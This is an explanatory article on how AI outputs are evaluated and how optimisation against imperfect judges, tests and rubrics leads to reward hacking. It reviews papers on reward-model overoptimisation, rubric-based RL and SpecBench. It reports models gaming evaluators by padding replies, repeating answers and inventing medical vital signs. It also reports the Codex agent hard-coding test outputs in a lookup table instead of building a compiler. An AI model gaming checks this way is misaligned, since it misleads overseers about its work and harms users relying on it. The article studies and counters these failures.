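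The formal statement can also differ from the claim it is meant to express. In November, Anthropic published a 70-page proof by a Claude model of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns how many steps certain algebraic calculations need. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Lean had confirmed that it proves the statements in the formal files, but a person has to confirm that those statements express the conjecture. Reading a statement and its definitions should usually take far less time than reading 70 pages of proof.

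Lean is an excellent evaluator if the success criterion is a true theorem, but it cannot assess whether a paper explains anything. One mathematician who looked at OpenAI's manuscripts called some of them AI slop, and another reported that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of the colleague's favourite problems. If the criterion includes human understanding, mathematicians still have to rely on one another's judgement.

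### Research papers written by agents

Empirical research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked people who wrote the originals to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data that doesn't fit its assumptions. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits.

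The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. They criticised poorly motivated experiments, unclear writing and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no internal signal would work. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. An agent knows at once when a program crashes, but it gets no comparable feedback when it has asked a question badly.

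The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and over fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human graders later emphasised, such as hand-picked test cases, though it listed them alongside minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign of a *generator–verifier gap*, meaning that the models judged research better than they produced it, but say they cannot establish how accurate the reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

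Good criticism did not lead to good papers either. When a reviewer criticised a study's design, the agents usually narrowed their claims or added caveats instead of starting again. Even an accurate verdict can be too little help for the generator to improve.

Human judgement took a lot of work here as well. The graders needed days to assess the papers, and they could assess them in such depth because they had already spent months on the same questions. Less specialised reviewers are far less consistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

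The study can't measure how much easier it is to judge an output than to produce it, because it had only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. It also doesn't test Wentworth's adversary, because Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

### Where judging is easier

Leike's claim holds best when a correct output comes with evidence that anyone can check, such as a route shorter than a given length, a formal proof whose statement people have read, or a demonstrated break-in. It also holds for many products and routine jobs whose faults soon become obvious and do little damage. But even ordinary purchases, such as the chairs and desks Wentworth mentions, can have faults that take time to appear. A buyer can tell immediately whether a chair is usable, but may take much longer to connect a sore neck with the way it is set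 up. The retailer can instantly check a promised refund against its policy, but nobody can confirm from a reply's text alone that no customer will misunderstand it.

The claim has much less support for open-ended research and for assurances that something has no serious flaw. Kirgis and colleagues' method would test the claim for research more clearly if the AI reviewers also had to assess strong papers, without being told which papers were strong. A useful reviewer would accept most of the strong papers and still reject the weak ones, with much less effort than doing the research.

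Leike proposes a randomised experiment to test how well evaluators find hidden flaws. Researchers have a model introduce a subtle flaw into a real answer. Each evaluator then sees either the original or the flawed version and looks for a flaw, with or without help from an AI assistant. The model that plants the flaws should be as strong as the assistant, and the flaws have to look natural, or evaluators may learn to spot tampering instead of mistakes.

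To settle the dispute with Wentworth, researchers would also have to train the flaw-planting model against the evaluators and record how long each judgement takes. Christiano's division of labour would have passed a serious test if assisted evaluators kept finding the flaws as that model grew stronger, without rejecting more sound answers or taking longer than they would need to do the work themselves. If they started missing flaws, the retailer could not rely on an evaluator's good record with ordinary replies after training an assistant against that evaluator.

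## How far can a proxy be optimised before quality falls?

Wahi uses an invented generator to show how an evaluator's good record on ordinary outputs can mislead. The generator has only five possible outputs, so the effect of more optimisation pressure can be calculated exactly.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
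| D | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 |

The proxy is within 0.1 of true quality on output types A, B and C, which make up 96% of the generator's outputs. It overrates D and E, and gives its highest score to E, which is nearly worthless and appears once in 200 outputs.

Best-of-*n* returns C when at least one draft is C and none is D or E. A single draft scores no higher than C with probability 0.96 and no higher than B with probability 0.8, so the chance of returning C is 0.96^*n* − 0.8^*n*. For eight drafts that is 0.72 − 0.17, or 55%. In general, if *F*ᵢ is the probability that one draft scores no higher than output *i*, best-of-*n* returns output *i* with probability *F*ᵢ^*n* − *F*ᵢ₋₁^*n*. Averaging over the five outputs gives these results:

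| Drafts (*n*) | Proxy score | True quality | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | A (50%) |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | C (55%) |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | D (65%) |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | E (99%) |

The first few extra drafts replace worthless outputs with good ones. Quality peaks at eight drafts, and further drafts mostly replace good outputs with ones the proxy overrates. The proxy score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

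Wahi's second proxy makes its one large error on the most common output, A, which it scores at 0.9 instead of 0. Its scores for the other four outputs are within 0.05 of the truth. With this proxy, quality falls from the start, from 0.31 with one draft to 0.18 with two and less than 0.01 with eight. This error is far easier to find in advance because it affects half of all ordinary outputs.

### Measured curves for reward models

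Drawing such a curve for a real system takes many quality ratings, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), scored pairs of replies and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a generator against each small model, by best-of-*n* or by RL, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score typically rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

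They plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence depends only on *n*. Suppose all possible outputs are ranked by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draft is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of *n* drafts then lands at rank *u* with density *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs. Since log *u* averages −1/*n* there, the result is the upper bound that Wahi cites:

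KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The bound is exact when no two outputs tie. Wahi's generator produces many identical drafts, so its best-of-8 has a divergence of 1.11, below the formula's 1.20.

Two curves fitted the gold score *R*, measured as the gain over the original generator:

- for best-of-*n*, *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- for RL, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* describes the early improvement and *β* how strongly overoptimisation then lowers the score. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and loses all its gains at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The RL curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The RL formula probably doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

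The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 and found that the formula still fitted. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data they used to choose it.

Larger proxy models gave higher peaks and less overoptimisation, and *β* fell smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxy, but training four times on the same ones did not. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with higher quality and gained less than one with 1.2 billion. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

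Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could not make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produces replies unlike those the proxy was trained on.

The main limitation is that the gold model stands in for people. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from a large one, and leaves out any mistakes human raters would have made. If the retailer's customers rate flattery highly, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would show no overoptimisation by this measure, but the assistant would still flatter them.

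### Later experiments

The same shape has since appeared with other methods. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts a generator directly from people's comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the RL curve also fitted DPO and similar methods, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length did not stop the decline, so long-windedness was not the only exploit.

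The pattern also appears when a rubric supplies the reward. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the independent score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training rubric's score climbed to 72%.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-*n* accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rises and then falls with more drafts. When the paper's remedy lowered the scores of atypical drafts, accuracy kept improving as the number of drafts grew. In Wahi's first example, a similar penalty on rare outputs would count against D and E. It would not correct the second proxy, whose error is on the most common output.

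Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the generator changes. Gao and colleagues estimated from their RL curve that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by *βd* log *k*. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round. Later work summarised by Wang and colleagues found that retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

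The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. A dataset of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* replies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2*M* replies is only about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above the average, and no use of the data can reliably find a better one. A KL budget of *K* sets a similar limit of √(2*K*) standard deviations. Apart from constants, the achievable gain therefore grows as

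√(min{log *M*, *K*}).

So the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one mainly allows more exploitation of the evaluator's errors.

To test the data part of the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The height of the peak followed √(log *M*) closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well. The theory also assumes that replies are unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about replies outside the dataset, although real reward models do generalise. The fits concern the peak's height, so they support the advice on KL budgets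 only indirectly.

### KL penalties and extreme errors

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the KL penalty in RL. A larger penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the generator's starting point, but the gold score at that distance stayed the same. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting point, which had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

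*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty can work depends on how common extreme errors are. The paper treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. The error is *light-tailed* if the chance of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size, and *heavy-tailed* if the chance falls more slowly than any exponential, as with many financial losses.

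Suppose the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/*t*² chance of an error above *t*. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million outputs. Training that made such errors appear in 1% of outputs would raise the average proxy score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.08. Making errors above 100,000 appear once in 10,000 outputs would also add at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0013. The generator could therefore earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, by behaving normally almost all the time and occasionally producing a vastly overrated reply, without being any better than the original model.

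With a light tail, such as a chance of *e*^(−*t*), the same two changes require a KL divergence of about 9.9 and 10. Extreme errors are so rare that making them common takes a lot of KL divergence, and aiming for larger errors doesn't reduce the amount. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality.

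Two open reward models were tested for heavy tails on tens of thousands of random or model-written sequences. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. A direct search was also run for sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best sequence from that search in 1% of replies would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might have found worse cases.

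If reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so their reassuring theorem does not apply. Suppose the retailer's judge scores very good and very bad replies exactly right but is erratic about mediocre ones, with errors that average zero. If those errors vary more than quality does, the highest scores will go mostly to mediocre replies that the judge happens to overrate. Selecting for ever higher scores then eventually yields replies of average quality, even though the judge's errors are light-tailed.

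A score with a fixed maximum prevents catastrophic overoptimisation, because no single output can earn an enormous reward. Ordinary overoptimisation can still happen, as it did with both of Wahi's proxies, which run from 0 to 1. Capping a score can also remove information that matters. For example, if a trading system's reward stops falling once losses reach a set amount, it does nothing to discourage much larger losses.

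### Stopping at the peak

If quality rises and then falls, a team could stop optimising at the peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-*n* to an auction in which the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the item most. They argue that for a broad class of selection methods, true quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wahi's proxies produce two of these patterns, a rise followed by a fall and a steady decline.

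Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded measure of true quality, the average quality of best-of-*n* outputs changes direction at most once as *n* grows. This claim is too broad. Suppose an evaluator ranks all outputs, and the bottom 50% are worthless, the next 40% good, the next 9.9% worthless and the top 0.1% good. The chance that best-of-*n* returns a good output is 40% for one draft, rises to 61% for three, falls to 7% for 30 and rises to 99% for 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as in Wahi's first example.

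When true quality has a single peak, the HedgeTune algorithm can find it and set the number of drafts accordingly. It can also tune a softer form of selection that usually, but not always, picks the top-scoring draft. Both uses require some outputs whose true quality is known. Stopping a training run early requires them too, because the proxy score keeps rising after true quality peaks. The retailer would need staff to mark samples of replies at intervals during training, with each sample large enough to distinguish a real fall in quality from chance.

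### A few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without using the correct answers. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly the accuracy of a model trained with the correct answers.

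When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problems. They repeated the final answer many times or included claims that it was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator accepted them. Adding three other models as evaluators did not prevent the collapse.

Next, Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers to 10% of them and fell only slightly when it had answers to 1%. They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgement of correctness. The logarithm may also help, because it heavily penalises a firm "no". Raising the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds about 0.1 to the reward, while dropping it from 90% to 0.1% subtracts 6.8. A trick that usually raises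 the reward slightly can therefore lower it on average if it occasionally fails badly.

Stopping early would also have avoided the collapse, but it would have left the evaluator just as easy to fool. The result is encouraging for tasks where a team can get a few reliable answers. But it comes from one small model and one set of problems with exact numerical answers, so 1% may be far too little for other models or problems. The known answers would have less effect if the retailer's experts disagreed about the right reply, or if the assistant could tell which questions they had checked.

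### Which outputs to label

A team with a limited budget for expert labels also has to choose which outputs to label. A random sample from the current model may miss the errors that optimisation will exploit. In Wahi's first example, a sample of 100 ordinary outputs has a 61% chance of containing no E, whereas more than a quarter of the outputs chosen by best-of-64 are E.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose *envelope sampling*. They assume that the judge is roughly right, and consider every corrected version of it within a set distance. For each possible output, they take the highest probability that a model trained against any of those versions would give it. They scale these values to add up to 1, and choose outputs to label from the resulting distribution, the envelope. In practice, they first train a model against the uncorrected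 judge, then sample from that model while giving its less likely outputs extra weight. Experts label the sample, and the team corrects the judge before training the model it plans to use.

Envelope sampling can save many labels when bad outputs are rare. Suppose there are *K* equally likely kinds of bad output that together make up a share *ε* of what the original model produces. Suppose also that the team can correct the judge only on outputs the team has labelled. Finding all the bad kinds then takes on the order of *K* log *K* labels with envelope sampling, and about 1/*ε* times as many with ordinary sampling.

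Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions where the user had already suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising against the judge raised that to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from the original model left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all of those labels went to correct answers. Using 256 labels from the envelope instead lowered it to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and over 14,000 from the original model. The researchers allowed only two answers per question and calculated the effect of optimisation instead of training a model, so the experiment tests the sampling method cleanly but does not test a full system.

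The second experiment did involve training a model, which wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the original model, 19.8% of the notes written after training contained three or more invented vital signs. When they came from the envelope, 1.0% did, compared with 1.6% before any training. A separate quality score fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with the original model's notes and rose to 0.658 with notes from the envelope. Labelling notes from the envelope prevented a serious decline, but training improved quality very little. A language model supplied the labels and the quality scores, so doctors might have judged the notes differently.

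The method relies on the judge being close to the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues admit a team usually can't verify. The team must also train a model that exploits the judge, though nobody has to deploy that model. The retailer would train a trial assistant against the current judge, have staff mark its replies, and fix the judge before training the real assistant.

### Training, selection and prompting at equal distance

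Wahi uses the same five outputs to compare three ways of optimising. For training, he multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its proxy score times a strength setting, which gives the best possible result under a KL penalty. For prompting, he uses a single dial that shifts probability from A towards E in fixed proportions, and he limits how far the dial can turn. These are simplified stand-ins, since real training may not find the best result and real prompts do not work like a dial. Setting all three to the KL divergence of best-of-8 under the first proxy gives:

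| Method | KL divergence | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Selection (best-of-8) | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Prompting | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The distances are equal and the proxy scores are nearly equal, but prompting produces lower quality because its dial moves more probability to E. The order changes under stronger pressure. Quality falls to 0.40 at the highest training strength Wahi tried and approaches 0.10 under selection. Under prompting it falls only to 0.60, because the dial reaches its limit there.

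That limit does not protect quality when the second proxy is optimised. At full strength, prompting lowers quality to 0.04, while training lowers it to about 0.09. The overrated output was already common, so even a restricted method could easily make it more common.

Distance predicts quality equally poorly when the method stays the same and the proxy changes. Under the first proxy, best-of-8 moves a distance of 1.11 and raises quality by 0.37. Under the second, best-of-2 moves only 0.17 but lowers quality by 0.13.

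A KL limit does cap the damage. Let *M* be the gap between the evaluator's largest overestimate and its largest underestimate. Wahi shows that optimisation can change the average overestimate by at most *M*√(KL/2). For best-of-8 under the first proxy, this bound is 0.75, but the actual change is only 0.10. For best-of-2 under the second, the bound is 0.27 and the actual change is 0.23. A team that knew only the two KL distances would have expected the first case to be worse.

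Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is useful for tracking one optimisation method but not for comparing methods. In their experiments, RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to reach a given gold score and to overoptimise. Training can change a model's style in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, although RL eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

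Best-of-*n* can return only what the generator drafts. If one reply in 10,000 contains a particular exploit, 16 drafts will include it about 0.16% of the time, whereas training could make it routine. A prompt edit can also do this, since the same instruction affects every later reply. Limiting the number of words or edits does not limit KL divergence.

If training can produce every behaviour that a set of prompts can, its worst case must be at least as bad as theirs. But a training run may never reach that worst case, while a prompt search may quickly find a serious exploit, as in Wahi's production case. The retailer would learn more from reading the replies that have become more common and checking whether the judge overrates them than from measuring how far the assistant has moved.

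## Can better tests and rubrics close the gap?

Once the retailer knows which replies its judge overrates, it can repair the evaluator before training the assistant again. For code, that means changing the tests, and for open-ended work it usually means changing the rubric or the judge that applies it. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that such repairs help, although much of the gap between score and quality remained.

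### Two errors of a test suite

Suppose the retailer asks a coding agent for a function that calculates refunds. According to the specification, customers get the full price back if they return an item within 30 days of delivery, and nothing after that. This version is correct:

```
def refund(price, days):
    return price if days <= 30 else 0
```

The team tests a £50 item returned on day 10, which should give 50, and on day 45, which should give 0. An incorrect function that allows 40 days instead of 30 passes both tests. So does one that outputs 50 on day 10 and 0 on every other day, whatever the item cost. Adding tests for an £80 item returned on days 30 and 31 would catch both.

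A test suite can also reject correct programs. Suppose another test requires an error message when the number of days is negative, even though the specification doesn't mention this case. The correct function above returns the full price and fails the test, so training against it would penalise correct code.

Adding tests reduces the first error but can increase the second. If each of 100 tests had an independent 0.5% chance of requiring something unstated, the suite would have a 39% chance of containing at least one such test.

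On hard tasks, many of the programs that pass a test suite can be wrong, even if the suite rarely accepts wrong programs. Suppose only 1% of an agent's drafts are correct, and the suite accepts all of those and rejects 99% of the wrong ones. About half of the drafts that pass are then wrong. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that one will pass, but it doesn't change the proportion of passing drafts that are wrong.

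Tests that reject correct work had a large effect on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes a problem in existing Python code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate among the other tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI chose the audited ones for their high failure rate. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass could reflect memory instead of skill. It concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

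### Features that fail in combination

A test suite may cover every feature without testing how the features work together. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, whose reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a data-format parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. It can run these tests and revise its code as often as its budget allows. The hidden tests combine features that the specification requires to work together. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The reference version passes every test, so the tasks are solvable. The gap is the pass rate on the visible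 tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

Most agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gap was larger on longer tasks. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version, the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length alone predicts the gap poorly, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect fit. Longer tasks also had far fewer visible tests per line of code, which may explain part of the growth. Short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines, and long ones averaged 54 for about 45,600.

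Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Even with a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, the agent Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points, depending on how it searched for solutions. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened.

A gap does not always mean the agent cheated. The most common fault was writing separate code for each feature, with no shared record of details such as column names, so queries that combined features failed. One database with this fault passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An agent that couldn't build a large system would produce the same kind of gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking.

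Deliberate exploits were rare, but the C compiler task produced an extreme one. The agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, instead of writing a program that translates C code. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it because the lookup table scored higher.

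Zhao and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding combined tests to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that the extra tests help when an agent can build the system but has had no signal to do so, and can backfire when the combinations are too hard for it.

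The kinds of test may matter more than the number. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs, all of which the compiler passes. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three values to a function that takes two. The suite used to build it checks only that valid programs work, so exposing the fault would have taken a few invalid programs rather than hundreds more valid ones.

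### How a rubric becomes a reward

Open-ended replies rarely have an exact test, so developers often train on rubrics instead. A person or a model writes criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight, which is positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. A model judge then marks each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

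reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring signs)

Suppose the retailer assigns 5 to giving the correct delivery date, 3 to explaining how to return the item, and −2 to promising a refund that the policy does not allow. A reply that gives only the correct date, and so avoids the false promise, scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. A reply that gives the date and the explanation but also makes the false promise scores (5 + 3)/10, or 0.8, so training would favour it. If the retailer changes the last weight to −4, the scores become 0.75 and 0.67, and training would favour the honest reply. The right criteria can therefore still reward the wrong reply if their weights are wrong.

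During training, the generator writes several replies to the same prompt. The training algorithm makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

### Mistakes by the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues looked separately at errors by the judge and omissions from the rubric.

To study the judge's mistakes, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is cheap and fairly weak, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more. A panel of three leading models from different companies assessed the results but took no part in training. On replies written before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92% of each.

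Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the weighted share of criteria the judge had just started to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's 83% agreement on ordinary replies was therefore a poor guide to the reliability of its new credits.

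The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept its gains.

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge passed a reply that met only part of a criterion. For example, if the retailer's rubric required a refund amount and a deadline, the judge might pass a reply that gave only the amount. In 35%, it gave credit for something the reply implied but never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point instead of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should prevent many errors of the first kind, though Mahmoud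 and colleagues did not test this.

The panel can be wrong too. Its members matched the verdicts of medical and scientific experts about as well as experts match one another on similar benchmarks, but they may share blind spots with the judges. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this uncertainty by building known biases into the judge. They therefore know which behaviour earns undeserved reward and can identify when a generator starts to exploit a bias during training. They can also compare how easily the generator discovers each bias and how far it can exploit it. But real judges have several biases at once, and these may interact.

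### Omissions from the rubric

A better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the version trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

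On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points. It lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The trained model learned to write long replies that covered many points, including more false ones. Its replies became 2.8 times as long, and the replies of the model trained under the weak judge became 4.1 times as long.

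This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or penalised unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead. A generator can meet a criterion that rewards including something by adding text, even if the text is inaccurate.

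This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model on a rubric with more weight on errors. The panel that compared replies without a rubric also had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they put extra weight on the qualities that the rubric neglected. Without them, doctors might have preferred the original model less often.

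### Hiding criteria at random

A model learns a trick most easily when the trick earns credit at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* makes that credit uncertain by ignoring a new random share of each rubric at each step, usually 30% or 50%, while keeping at least three criteria. All replies to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the algorithm can still compare them. Testing uses the full rubric, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

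Hiding criteria only rescales a reply's average lead over its group, but it makes some leads less reliable than others. Suppose one reply is four points ahead on a single criterion, and another is one point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, the first reply loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. This should slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it caused their results.

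They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate true quality on separate benchmarks. The table shows percentages averaged over training steps 400 to 600. A criterion counts as over-credited if the training judge passes it but the stronger model rejects it.

| Subject and model size | Quality, full rubric | Quality, 50% hidden | Over-credited, full rubric | Over-credited, 50% hidden |
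|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 47.1 | 41.2 |
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 40.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 44.1 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 43.4 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

The best score during training was similar with and without dropout, so the method mainly slows the later decline. In the largest science run, quality fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 under the full rubric and 16.4 points, about a quarter less, when dropout hid half the criteria. Without dropout, the late replies were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science reply ran to the length limit.

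Hiding too many criteria can also make results worse. In the medical runs with the largest model, hiding 60% of the criteria led to slightly lower quality than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what mattered.

Most of these figures come from one training run each, and chance may account for some of the smaller gains. The researchers ran the medical 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout twice. Quality was 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. This three-point difference makes the two-point gain for the largest medical model hard to trust, but the seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

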